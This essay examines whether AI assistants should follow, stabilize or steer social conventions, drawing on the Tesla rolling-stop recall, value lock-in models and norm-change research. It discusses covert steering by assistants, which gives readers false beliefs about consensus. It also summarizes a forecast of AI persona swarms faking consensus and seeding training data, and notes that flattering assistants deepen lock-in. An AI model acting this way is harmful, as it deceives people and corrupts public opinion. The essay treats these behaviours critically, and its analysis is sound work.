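Tesla built the custom into its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta). A "rolling stop" function let a car pass through an intersection with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the driver had to have turned the function on, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists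 nearby.

Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, twice in January 2022 and issued a recall the day after the second meeting, Consumer Reports reported. The recall covered up to 53,822 cars (NHTSA, 2022). Tesla told the agency that it knew of no related crashes or injuries, but its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, described the function as a safety defect because entering such an intersection without stopping may make a collision more likely.

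The argument for following gives this function little support. It worked only when the car detected nobody nearby, so there was nobody to coordinate with. A driver who rolls through an empty intersection saves a few seconds whatever other drivers do, which makes rolling a widespread habit rather than a convention in Lewis's sense. The people affected hadn't settled the matter either. The owner had turned the function on, but a pedestrian the car failed to detect would have had a say only through the law, which in most states required a stop. The Drive pointed out that the safeguards also depended on the car correctly detecting what was around it.

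Other driving customs are closer to conventions. If traffic is moving slightly above the speed limit, a car that keeps to the limit makes others brake or overtake, so the safest speed depends partly on how fast others are driving. When two cars reach a stop sign together, a car that never edges forward may confuse the other driver. A developer can legally follow local custom on how a car signals that it will yield.

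When most drivers break a traffic law, an AI meant to follow current conventions could follow either the drivers or the law, since people also make the laws. An AI developer has more reason than an individual driver to choose the law. A driver who rolls through a stop sign makes one decision and risks a fine, while a company that programs a car to do it decides for every owner who turns the function on. If people want rolling stops to be legal, they can change the law, and developers can then update the software.

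## The case for stabilizing a convention

A self-driving car that stops at every stop sign is following the law, even if many drivers don't. No law covers greetings, so the case for keeping "Dear" must rest on other reasons. People may have planned around the convention, a small group may be behind the change, or the convention may help newcomers learn how their society works. These arguments are independent and support different kinds of stabilizing.

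### People plan around conventions

Hume thought that property rests on a convention that "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression" (quoted in Latsis 2006). In Lewis's account, conventions last because people expect each other to keep to them, and people also plan around those expectations. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* gives the example of priority at road junctions. In some places the driver on the less important road gives way, in others the driver coming from the left does, and a visitor can struggle to tell which practice applies. If the local practice changes, drivers who have learned it can no longer rely on it.

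The economist Friedrich Hayek held that rules nobody designed can contain knowledge that no single person has, so someone who replaces one may not know what purpose it served. This argument is weak for a greeting, because another greeting would have worked as well, and in Young's model a population can keep a convention its members like less than the alternative. Another economist, Robert Sugden, argued in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) that conventions can acquire moral force, since people who follow one come to resent those who harm them by breaking it. His argument fits the lawyers who take offence at a missing "Dear".

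Lawyers and political theorists discuss reliance in terms of "legitimate expectations". Brown (2018), in *The real price of legitimate expectations*, argues that government agencies should not have unlimited discretion to change their policies. His reasons include building trust, making credible commitments and sparing people the pain of frustrated plans. But he would let an agency frustrate expectations for the public good if it pays adequate compensation.

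Nobody established "Dear" as a policy for opening letters, so nobody owes compensation when it fades. The closest parallel to an agency changing its policy is an AI developer whose update changes how millions of letters open, because the developer decides and other people have to adjust. People's reliance on a convention is therefore a good argument against sudden updates. It is a weaker argument for resisting a change that people are making themselves, since those who have adapted to the new convention rely on it too. Reliance also doesn't justify keeping an unjust convention, even though people plan around it.

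Slowing a change can even make it more disruptive. If a share x of people write "Hi" and the rest write "Dear", two people chosen at random use different greetings with probability 2x(1 − x). If x rises steadily from zero to one, this probability averages one third, however long the change takes. A change that takes six years therefore produces twice as many mismatches as one that takes three. Delay helps people who need time to prepare, such as a firm with thousands of printed forms, but it prolongs the confusion for everyone else. An AI system can protect many of those who relied on the old convention with less disruption by continuing to understand that convention after it has stopped using it.

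### Protection from small groups and noise

Small committed groups overturned conventions both in Centola's experiment and in populations of AI agents. If an AI system quickly adopts the convention such a group is promoting, the letters it writes would help the group spread it. A system that keeps the old convention raises the number of committed people the group needs.

The drawback of stabilizing a convention is that it makes change harder for every minority, whatever the minority wants. A system that only counts words can't distinguish campaigners against a demeaning form of address from pranksters. The argument for stabilizing is more convincing when a group fakes popular support, for example by flooding a system with invented examples. But the remedy is to check whether the examples come from real people, and a system that follows conventions can do this as well as one that stabilizes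 them.

Noise can also look like change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, these people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to have simplified their decisions by considering fewer of the patients' characteristics. Others' answers seemed to vary randomly.

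Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should adapt when people's choices change because they have reconsidered, but not when they change because people were tired, and that the choices alone don't reveal the reason. Their example is judgments about kidneys, which aren't conventions, but a system that follows changes in how people greet each other faces the same problem with each user. The problem matters less across a whole population. Suppose 80 percent of people favour one option and a tenth of all answers are slips. Then 74 percent of answers will favour that option both this month and next, so the slips don't produce a trend. An assistant that adapts to one person can't average over many people, so it has more reason to wait for repeated evidence.

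### Silly rules as information

The third argument concerns rules that seem to do nothing. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if keeping it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. Their main example comes from the Awá people of Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, though a cold arrow works too. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and he doesn't socialize with the rest of the village. The Awá take these rules seriously because they connect to beliefs about masculinity and the world of spirits.

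The paper's explanation is that silly rules show whether a group still enforces its rules in general. In the model, a group has 100 members, and each interaction goes as follows:

1. Chance pairs two members, draws a rule, and makes one member the potential victim and the other a bystander.
2. Members who punish violations pay a small cost to show that they do.
3. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
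4. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Before each interaction, members can leave for good and receive nothing from then on. Ignoring the small cost, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, but nobody knows the true share.

Suppose a member believes that 60 percent of bystanders are punishers. If that belief carries the weight of 50 earlier encounters, meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59 percent. If a shock to confidence reduces the weight to two encounters, the same meeting lowers the estimate to 40 percent. Silly rules add encounters without replacing the important ones. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, the member sees ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise take to see one. If six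 of those ten are punishers, the estimate stays at 60 percent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups in each condition. When members were already confident, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them were more likely to shrink or collapse. After a shock to confidence, when signals were little burden, about 75 percent of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers fell to 40 percent, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

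Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a second possible benefit, practice. Their agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error to gather berries in a simulated field. Each population had 12 agents, and eight took part at a time. Berries were worth 4 points each, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only 1 point for each berry it ate. The delay made it hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

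Agents could also zap each other, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and an attacker that zapped it gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Other populations had the same taboo and a second one on a harmless berry. The rest had no taboos.

Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when it was taboo, and they learned better when a silly rule also forbade a second berry. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in total than groups with only the important rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The silly rule probably helped because it led to more violations early on, which gave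 agents more practice at punishing. Once punishment was reliable, agents learned faster what to avoid. When the researchers tested agents one at a time in an otherwise empty room, those from populations with the silly rule punished a marked agent more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more.

The advantage in total points appeared only in the middle of training, as the researchers acknowledge in an earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021). They suggest that the continuing burden of maintaining a useless rule may explain this. They also built the taboos and the reward for punishing into the experiment, so it doesn't show that a useful set of silly rules would arise by itself. *Reading the Room* (2026), which tests language models on 48 invented norms, repeats the claim that arbitrary rules stabilize social order but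 cites earlier work for it.

Even if the claim is true of people, it gives an AI system little reason to stabilize conventions. Both mechanisms depend on enforcement, so they apply to social norms and not to conventions that people keep without the threat of punishment. Compliance alone also wouldn't provide either benefit. If an assistant always writes "Dear", people don't learn whether anyone would object to "Hi". In the berry experiment, agents that never broke the taboo would have given the others no practice at punishing. To provide these benefits, the assistant would have to rebuke people for their greetings, which few users would want.

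An AI system that enforced silly rules could also make them misleading. If most of a group's human punishers were gone, the remaining members would still see plenty of enforcement and might stay when they should leave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether enforcement by robots would weaken the signal, and whether having many self-driving cars that ignore silly rules would have the same effect as having fewer such rules.

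Newcomers may also be able to learn rules without seeing any punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents inferred norms by watching experienced agents and maintained those norms as the population changed. This explains how agents learn what a rule is, but not why they would obey it. The language models in NormGym, by contrast, learned very little from seeing others comply.

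### Outdated conventions and missing groups

Stabilizing conventions preserves bad ones as well as good ones. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a method that trains artificial agents on children's stories to teach them normal behaviour. Stories from 10 or 20 years ago can reflect ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion, and a robot that is slow to drop those ideas may help perpetuate them.

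The training data also largely determine which convention a model treats as established. If a community's manners hardly appear in the data, as with the Persian etiquette that models handle badly, a "stabilizing" assistant may bring in someone else's convention, which steers the community even if the developer didn't intend it. Where the AI share is high, a fixed assistant can stop a change that nearly everyone has made in their own writing, as the earlier calculations showed.

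### Value lock-in

Researchers use the term value lock-in for the worry that AI systems will entrench the values of one period. Qiu and colleagues' Lock-in Hypothesis is a version of it for false beliefs. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled it for values at Google DeepMind. Each simulated person has a personal assistant, and changing circumstances keep altering which values would serve people best. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, three things happen at every step:

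1. The person closes a fraction w of the distance to the values that would now serve them best.
2. The assistant, which acts on its picture of the person's past values, pulls the person back by a fraction α of the distance to that picture.
3. The assistant updates the picture, closing a fraction λ of its distance from the person.

Suppose the best values move at a steady speed v. Eventually the person and the picture move at the same speed, each some way behind. The picture keeps pace only if it trails the person by v/λ, so the assistant pulls the person back by αv/λ per step. To move at speed v despite this pull, the person must trail the best values by

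(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

At the paper's default settings, where w is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1, the person trails by 40v, twice as far as without an assistant. Raising the pull α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120v, while keeping α at 0.1 and having the assistant learn five times as fast reduces it to 24v. An assistant that never updated its picture would be a strict stabilizer. At the default settings, its user would move at a third of the speed of circumstances and fall further and further behind.

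The gap between the person and the picture, v/λ, doesn't depend on α. People in the model keep using an assistant that matches them, so they get no warning that a stronger pull is making both of them fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and point out that a flattering assistant would make the trap harder to notice.

They also simulated a sudden large change in circumstances. People with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while people with a strong one (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. This is better evidence of delay than of permanent lock-in. At the default settings, the slowest part of the recovery has a time constant of about 46 steps with the weak pull and about 128 with the strong one. The simulation ended 120 steps after the change, so the people with the strong pull may not have had time to recover.

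The delay gets worse if institutions respond to people's values, because people who lag also hold back the institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions move towards people's average values at rate κ, progress slows to 1/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)) of its outside speed. When κ equals w, this fraction is a half without assistants, a third at the default settings and a seventh when α is 0.5.

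These results assume that some values are best whatever people think. That assumption suits a norm that has to adapt to new circumstances, such as a rule about sharing water in a drought, but not a greeting, where the best choice is mostly what others use and a lag does little harm unless the new greeting is better. The model also has no tipping points, so it can't show whether a slow assistant would prevent a convention from changing at all.

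### Training systems to keep up with moral change

If delay is the danger, developers could train systems to move with people's values or ahead of them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test of this, *ProgressGym*, from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's text to stand in for the people of the time, and measured each model's values with 5,104 questions. The first of the test's three tasks is to match each century's values as they change, and the second is to anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the system and the simulated people influence each other, and the score depends on how close the simulated people's values come to those of later centuries.

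The researchers compared systems updated each century with systems trained on a projection of past trends. Under direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, updating did slightly better than the best projection at matching (7.03 against 6.95) and at anticipating (31.7 against 31.3). Projection did better when influence ran both ways (39.0 against 36.7). Under the older method, which first trains a separate model of people's preferences, projection did better at matching and anticipating, by wider margins. A simpler kind of projection never scored highest.

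The researchers call these results exploratory. Nearly all the text is in English, and they found that the century models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The comparison also includes no system that stays fixed, so it doesn't measure how much harm stabilizing would do. More seriously, two of the tasks count movement towards later values as progress, whatever those values are. *ProgressGym* argues that following isn't enough because it tends to reinforce the status quo. But a system that promotes values people don't yet hold is steering, and a projected trend doesn't show that the values are better.

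### Following after a delay

As a compromise, an assistant could follow people slowly by closing a fixed fraction of the gap between its usage and theirs in each round. The table shows what happens if a campaign makes "Hi" appear 30 points more common for five rounds, and how long the assistant takes to catch up with a real and lasting change.

| Fraction of the gap closed per round | Effect of the five-round campaign | Rounds to make nine tenths of a lasting change |
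|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 points | 4 |
| 10% | 12 points | 22 |
| 2% | 3 points | 114 |

An assistant slow enough to ignore the campaign takes more than a hundred rounds to accept a change that people have already made. Slowness also protects only against campaigns that end early. Centola's confederates never gave up, and a campaign lasting 114 rounds would move the slowest assistant as far as a genuine change would. The delay is the same whether people are replacing a stiff greeting or asking others to stop using an insulting name for them.

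Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should learn faster about its user, and pull the user less towards its current picture of them, whenever the user's values are far from the best ones. It needs to do both, because an assistant that only pulled less would keep its old picture and later drag the user back towards it. But the proposal assumes that the assistant can measure how far its user is from the best values, and when values are contested, people disagree about which are best. The researchers also warn that rapid adjustment could make a system swing back and forth.

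Another compromise is for the assistant to switch only after a set share of people has used the new convention for a set time. Suppose the greetings are equally good, the assistant writes 40 percent of letters, and it will switch once 60 percent of people have written "Hi" for a year. At 55 percent, "Hi" would win without the assistant. But while the assistant still writes "Dear", "Hi" appears in only 33 percent of all letters, so people gain by going back to "Dear". The change can therefore stall where people alone would have completed it. If enough committed people keep "Hi" above 60 percent for the year, every copy of the assistant switches at once, and the share of letters with "Hi" jumps from at least 36 percent to at least 76 percent.

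A 50 percent requirement avoids the stall in this example, but the assistant would then follow the majority after a delay, which would still hold back a better greeting. No such requirement would stop a minority that wins people over first. By the end of Centola's successful trials, most of the ordinary players were using the confederates' name, so a system that counted their choices would have recorded sustained human adoption.

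## The case for deliberately changing a convention

The argument for steering starts with people who are stuck with a convention they dislike, since following and stabilizing both do little for them. Some conventions are bad for nearly everyone and last only because anyone who abandoned them alone would be worse off. An actor that takes part in enough interactions could end such a convention with little effort, and so, according to the argument, it should.

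### Foot-binding and the marriage pledge

The standard example is Chinese foot-binding, which Mackie analysed in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) as a convention of the kind Lewis described. From the age of about six, girls had their feet bent and bandaged until the feet were about four inches long. This crippled them, and perhaps one in ten died. Even families that opposed the custom followed it, because they thought a daughter with natural feet could not make a proper marriage. The Manchu rulers banned it in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and again in 1847, but both bans failed.

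Footbinding then ended within about a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet was 99 percent in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie gives much of the credit to a technique that missionaries introduced among their converts in 1874. Parents joined a society and pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons meant that daughters with unbound feet could find husbands. One Chinese society eventually had 300,000 members.

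Invented payoffs with roughly the shape Mackie describes show how a minority could start the change. Let x be the share of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural. Binding a daughter's feet is worth 2x to a family, because bound feet stand out more as they become rarer. Leaving her feet natural is worth 6x − 2, because more families will accept her as x rises.

- If everyone binds, binding is worth 0 and natural feet −2, so no family leaves alone.
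- If a third of families leave together, each gets 0, which is what they had before. A larger group gains.
- Once half have left, natural feet are worth more even to a family outside the society, and the rest follow.

When a society had between a third and a half of all families, a member could still gain by breaking the pledge. But families had pledged in public, and breaking their word would damage their honour. The societies also publicised the harm of binding and told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet. If the campaign took 0.4 from the value of binding and added 0.4 to the value of natural feet, the tipping point would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent, and a society with a third of all families would already be past it.

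The anthropologist Hill Gates disputed this history. Her elderly respondents rarely remembered any campaign against binding. She found that it had been more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and argued that it declined when factory goods replaced what they made. On her account, binding was less of a burden on families than it seems, and it ended because the payoffs changed. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, and that other customs concerning women changed unevenly while footbinding disappeared for good. The two accounts are compatible, since a fall in the value of handwork would lower the tipping point just as a campaign does. But if Gates is right about the villages, the pledges alone would not have been enough there.

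### Customs without a tipping point

Mackie predicted that similar pledges would help end female genital cutting in Africa. He cited a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, in which 60 percent of the women wanted to abolish the practice but 66 percent planned to have it done to their daughters. In 1998 Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had come up with the pledge without having heard of his theory.

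*Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reviews a study of 45 Sudanese communities, which found that families who practiced female genital cutting lived next door to families who didn't. This differs from the pattern a simple coordination game would produce, in which nearly all families in a community would cut their daughters or nearly none would. Later work in Burkina Faso found evidence of a tipping point in some communities but not in others.

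Families seem to care what their neighbours do, but they differ in how many neighbours would have to stop before they stopped too. If they differ enough, a community can settle into a state where some families follow the custom and others don't, and a push for change then has only a small effect. The first step of the argument therefore holds for only some harmful customs, and knowing that a custom is harmful and widespread isn't enough to tell whether it is one of them.

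### Leading by example

The simplest way for an AI system to change a convention is to use the alternative every time, as Centola's confederates did. By the earlier calculations, an AI share of 40 percent could cut the share of people who have to switch first from 50 percent to 17 percent.

Deliberately changing a convention would do the developer almost no harm, but it would hurt users. If an assistant always writes "Hi" while everyone else still writes "Dear", recipients will blame the person who signed the letter. Users might at least have an excuse. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe an experiment with motor-taxi drivers in Kampala, who speed because other drivers think it is cool, though they privately dislike it. When the researcher paid drivers to obey the law and made the payments public, they could slow down without losing face. A lawyer whose letter begins with "Hi" could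 likewise say that the software chose the greeting.

Example alone can be very slow. Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, traced 2,541 changes in spelling and usage through English and Spanish books from 1800 to 2008. In their model, a share c of each year's authors is committed to one form. Of the others, a share γ uses whatever an authority recommends, and the rest copy the proportions they see in print. If no authority takes sides and the committed authors favour the new form, its share n changes each year to

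c + (1 − c)n

The old form therefore loses a fraction c of its remaining share every year. Spanish has two equivalent endings for the past subjunctive, so "colgar" (to hang) can become "colgara" or "colgase". Writers chose "-se" about 80 percent of the time in the early 19th century and about 20 percent two centuries later. The model fits this change with a committed share of only 0.5 percent. Amato and colleagues inferred that share from the curve, so some other small advantage of "-ra" might explain the curve as well. However, earlier research had found that people who prefer "-ra" tend to use only that ending.

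A minority of half a percent is enough here because Spanish readers understand either ending, so writers lose nothing by copying what they read. When a mismatch causes problems, people wait until more people have switched, and a minority that small can't change the convention. This is a problem for the argument for steering, because setting an example works most easily on conventions where matching hardly matters, and people are seldom trapped in those.

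### Rules from an authority

An authority can change a convention much faster. When the Royal Spanish Academy changed the spelling of 23 words, such as "quando" to "cuando" in 1815, the fitted value of γ was 20 percent a year. At that rate, a new spelling covers half the remaining distance to its final level in about three years. For 900 American spellings, such as "center", which dictionaries promoted without official power, γ was 2 percent, and the same progress takes about 30 years. The second figure is weaker evidence of what an authority can do, because Amato and colleagues aligned the words by the year each American spelling overtook the British one, not the year a dictionary recommended it.

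Books are also a favourable case, since a publisher can correct a manuscript. *Language policy and planning* points out that languages are often hard to control centrally, and that speakers may ignore a regulator's rule. People may also ignore laws against harmful customs. Senegal banned genital cutting in 1999. One study that La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott review found that the ban had no effect, or even backfired, where support for cutting was strong, but helped people to coordinate where opposition already existed. A later study concluded that the ban had reduced cutting overall. Similarly, China's bans on foot-binding in 1665 and 1847 failed, but a 1912 ban succeeded in many places, after leading opinion had turned against the practice.

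An AI developer has no such authority over people. It can decide only what its own system writes, so it is more like a dictionary publisher than the Academy, except that its system also writes people's letters for them.

### A date for everyone

Sweden changed a convention overnight in September 1967, when its drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right at five in the morning. The rest of continental Europe already drove on the right, and as Mackie explains, visitors to Sweden and Swedes abroad were causing accidents. But no driver could begin the change alone. When a religious party in Pakistan, where people drive on the left, told the pious to drive on the right, it had to withdraw the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

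A public date works because it changes everyone's expectations at once. Each Swedish driver could expect the others to be on the right that morning, so driving on the right was each driver's best choice. Nobody had to go first, and the size of the switching threshold didn't matter. The method only works if the announcement reaches everyone and everyone believes others will act on it.

A developer can set a date for changing a convention only for its own system. Suppose everyone writes "Dear", and an assistant that writes 40 percent of all letters changes to "Hi" overnight. Two correspondents chosen at random would then use different greetings 48 percent of the time, where before they always matched. If a bar association set a date for its members, the decision would be the lawyers' own, and assistants could make the change easier by switching on the same day.

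### Correcting false beliefs about other people

People sometimes keep to a custom because they misjudge what others think of it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold one view but think most others hold the opposite. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether correcting such a mistake changes behaviour in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work.

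They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same area, so that the average man knew 15 of the other 29. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each man said anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87 percent agreed that they should.
2. Each guessed how many others in the session had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. About three quarters guessed too low.
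3. A random half of the men saw the true figure for their session.
4. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

The researchers called the men three to five months later. In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either working from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. The company told a random group of the women that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

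| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Men who signed their wives up | 23% | 32% |
| Wives who later applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wives who later had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Women who chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Women who turned up for it | 15% | 26% |

The rise in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low. The study didn't detect a change in how many wives had jobs outside the home, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The later figures also depend on husbands' reports in a telephone survey that missed about a quarter of the men. The count of women who turned up for work is better evidence because the company recorded it.

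The men feared disapproval, so this is a social norm rather than a convention, but the method should apply to greetings too. If lawyers write "Dear" mainly because each thinks the others would mind "Hi", and few of them would, telling them how few could end the convention without anyone having to go first.

Similar experiments on genital cutting have had mixed results. Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues (*Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*) studied infibulation, the most harmful form of cutting, in Somalia. Community members overestimated support for it, and correcting them reduced the probability of infibulation by 39 percent two years later. In Ethiopia, Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (*Does it matter what others think?*, 2025) had interviewers tell parents how many people in a nearby community opposed cutting. The parents' beliefs and attitudes stayed the same.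 Fathers became 8 percentage points less likely to say they planned to have a daughter cut, but mothers' plans didn't change. The Saudi men received a stronger correction than this short script about another community, because they saw figures for the people sitting around them.

True information about what others plan to do can also discourage people from joining them. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a study in Hong Kong in which people became less likely to attend a protest after learning that more others planned to go than they had expected. They may have thought that a large crowd could manage without them. The method therefore depends on people wanting to do what most others do, as a lawyer choosing a greeting would.

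### Why a promising start can stall

A campaign that reaches only some people depends on them to influence the rest. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) examined when that happens in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*. In their models, everyone wants to conform to some extent, but people differ in other ways. Conformity could multiply the effect of an intervention many times or add almost nothing to it.

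They find that campaigners do better to target a representative sample than the people most open to change. Suppose that in a community of 100, 40 people will switch once 30 others have, and the remaining 60 will switch once 55 have. If a campaign persuades 30 of the first type, the other ten follow and the change stops at 40. If it persuades a representative 30, made up of 12 of the first type and 18 of the second, the other 28 of the first type follow, bringing the total to 58, which is enough for everyone else to switch. The easily persuaded would have switched anyway, so the campaign gains more from convincing stubborn people, although they are harder to convince.

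An assistant that wrote "Hi" only for users who liked the idea would make this mistake. Even if it wrote "Hi" for everyone, it would reach only people who use assistants, who may be more willing than most to drop an old convention.

Interventions can also fail because a custom marks membership in a group, as the experiment with partisan pictures showed. Efferson and colleagues find that success may then depend on breaking the link between the custom and the group's identity. This is particularly difficult for an outsider, according to the University of Lausanne's research summary, *Changing behavior*. That difficulty would apply to a large AI developer, which is an outsider to most of the world's societies.

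A change can also stop halfway. In Somalia, most families had already moved from infibulation to a milder form of cutting, and an analysis by Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025) suggests that the milder form may become the new norm instead of a step towards ending the practice. The Somali field experiment gives some reason for more hope. Correcting beliefs at first led more families to choose the milder form, but it also made parents more likely to say they would leave their younger daughters uncut.

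### Choosing for people who have not agreed

Even a developer that could overcome all of this might be wrong about which convention is better. Most conventions that an assistant affects are harder to judge than foot-binding, and the better option's advantage is small enough that the losses from switching can exceed it. Suppose that matching on the old convention is worth 1 point a year to each person, matching on the new one is worth 1.1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. If people switch steadily over three years, mismatches leave each of them 0.9 points worse off by the end, and they need another nine years under the better convention to make up the loss. If the developer has misjudged and the new convention is worth only 0.9, people never recover the loss, and going back would mean a second round of mismatches.

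The developer's judgment may also just be its own taste. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott ask who decides which norms are good, and warn that researchers like themselves risk "a form of cultural imperialism". Foreigners also had a large part in the campaign against foot-binding, but each family decided for itself whether to pledge, and by 1908 a committee of Chinese women had taken over leadership of the society that Western women had founded. A default greeting that changes in 50 countries on the same day gives people no comparable choice, since only the sender can edit it.

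A separate objection is that the developer would be manipulating readers, even if it were right about the convention. One person who always writes "Hi" in the hope that it will catch on manipulates nobody, because the letters accurately reflect that person's preference. When an assistant writes "Hi" in millions of letters for the same purpose, readers take them as evidence of what millions of people prefer. The convention then changes because the developer has given readers a false belief. The letters also go out under the names of users who haven't agreed to this.

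*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes what a hostile actor could do with the same mechanism. One operator could run thousands of AI personas that keep their identities over time, vary their wording and adapt to how people respond. By posting in many communities and liking one another's posts, the personas could make it look as if most people had independently reached the same opinion, and people would adjust their own opinions to match. The personas could also fill the web with text meant for the crawlers that collect training data, so that later AI systems learned the invented consensus. A pro-Kremlin network of websites already seems built for this, since it duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit.

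Schroeder and colleagues make clear that much of this is a forecast. Russia's human-run operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. They expect AI to do better because it costs less and adapts more easily. Even so, such a swarm and an assistant that covertly promotes a better greeting differ in their aims and stakes, but both influence people by making many choices from one source appear independent.

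Schroeder and colleagues also argue that well-meaning actors can't simply answer with swarms of their own, partly because such actors must not use deception or impersonation, which make the hostile swarms effective. They would allow AI agents to post counter-messages only under strict conditions, including clear labels and independent oversight. Even with these conditions, they call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use it to suppress dissent.

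### Whether open information is different

An assistant could instead influence conventions openly. Before a lawyer sends a letter, it might mention that 80 percent of the lawyers in a recent survey didn't mind "Hi", say where the figure came from, and leave the choice of greeting to the lawyer. If the figure is accurate, this answers the charge of manipulation, because the lawyer gains a truer belief about other people and knows that the assistant supplied it. The developer's taste also matters less, because the developer only needs to know what lawyers think, not which greeting is better. If most lawyers prefer "Dear", telling them so will help to preserve it.

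But a developer can also steer a convention by choosing which true things to mention. Gichohi and colleagues gave their information only to parents who had underestimated opposition to cutting, which was reasonable because they were trying not to encourage it. An assistant that reported surveys only when they favoured "Hi" would be just as selective, with much less justification. Bursztyn and colleagues, by contrast, gave the true figure to every man in the treatment group, including those who had overestimated support. A developer could likewise have the assistant report the figure whether or not it favours "Hi".

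The choice of survey question matters too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at a university in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment, but found a very different pattern when it asked about the effects on the family. Someone told only that 82 percent think women should be allowed to work may therefore get an incomplete idea of what others think. People may also act on a wrong figure until it comes true, as they might with an assistant's old habits.

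Open information also can't do everything that covert example can, because it ends a custom only if people already dislike it in private or come to dislike it once they learn more. Mackie describes women who had undergone infibulation and thought it normal to take 15 minutes to urinate, because they knew nobody for whom it was different. A survey of such a community might have found sincere support for the practice. The campaigners in China dealt with this by telling people about the harm and about other countries, as well as collecting pledges. An assistant could likewise answer questions about the alternatives to a custom.

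After that, the people who follow the convention decide whether to keep it. If an assistant truthfully told lawyers that enough of their colleagues objected to "Hi", the lawyers would keep "Dear", even if the developer was right that everyone would be happier without it.

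## Which policy fits which convention, and who may choose it

Lawyers can decide among themselves whether to keep using "Dear", because a mistake would do little harm and most of the people it affects are lawyers too. Other conventions are more dangerous to get wrong, or affect people who have no say in them. The table gives the best argument for each policy in five cases.

| Convention | For following | For stabilizing | For steering |
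|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting in a letter | Recipients get what they expect | A sudden update would change millions of letters at once | People may all prefer the rival, and a mistake does little harm |
| Outdated file format with a better rival | The recipient's software has to open the file | Archives and old programs depend on the format | Tests can show that the rival is better, but no firm gains by moving alone |
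| Who does which work at home | Couples know their own circumstances | One partner may have given up a job because of the arrangement | The partner who does worse may be unable to change it alone |
| Contested form of address | People can say how they want others to address them | People are still arguing about the change | The established form may insult the people it refers to |
| Road behaviour | A car that moves unlike the traffic around it can cause a crash | Everyone's safety depends on others keeping to the rule | A different rule might save lives |

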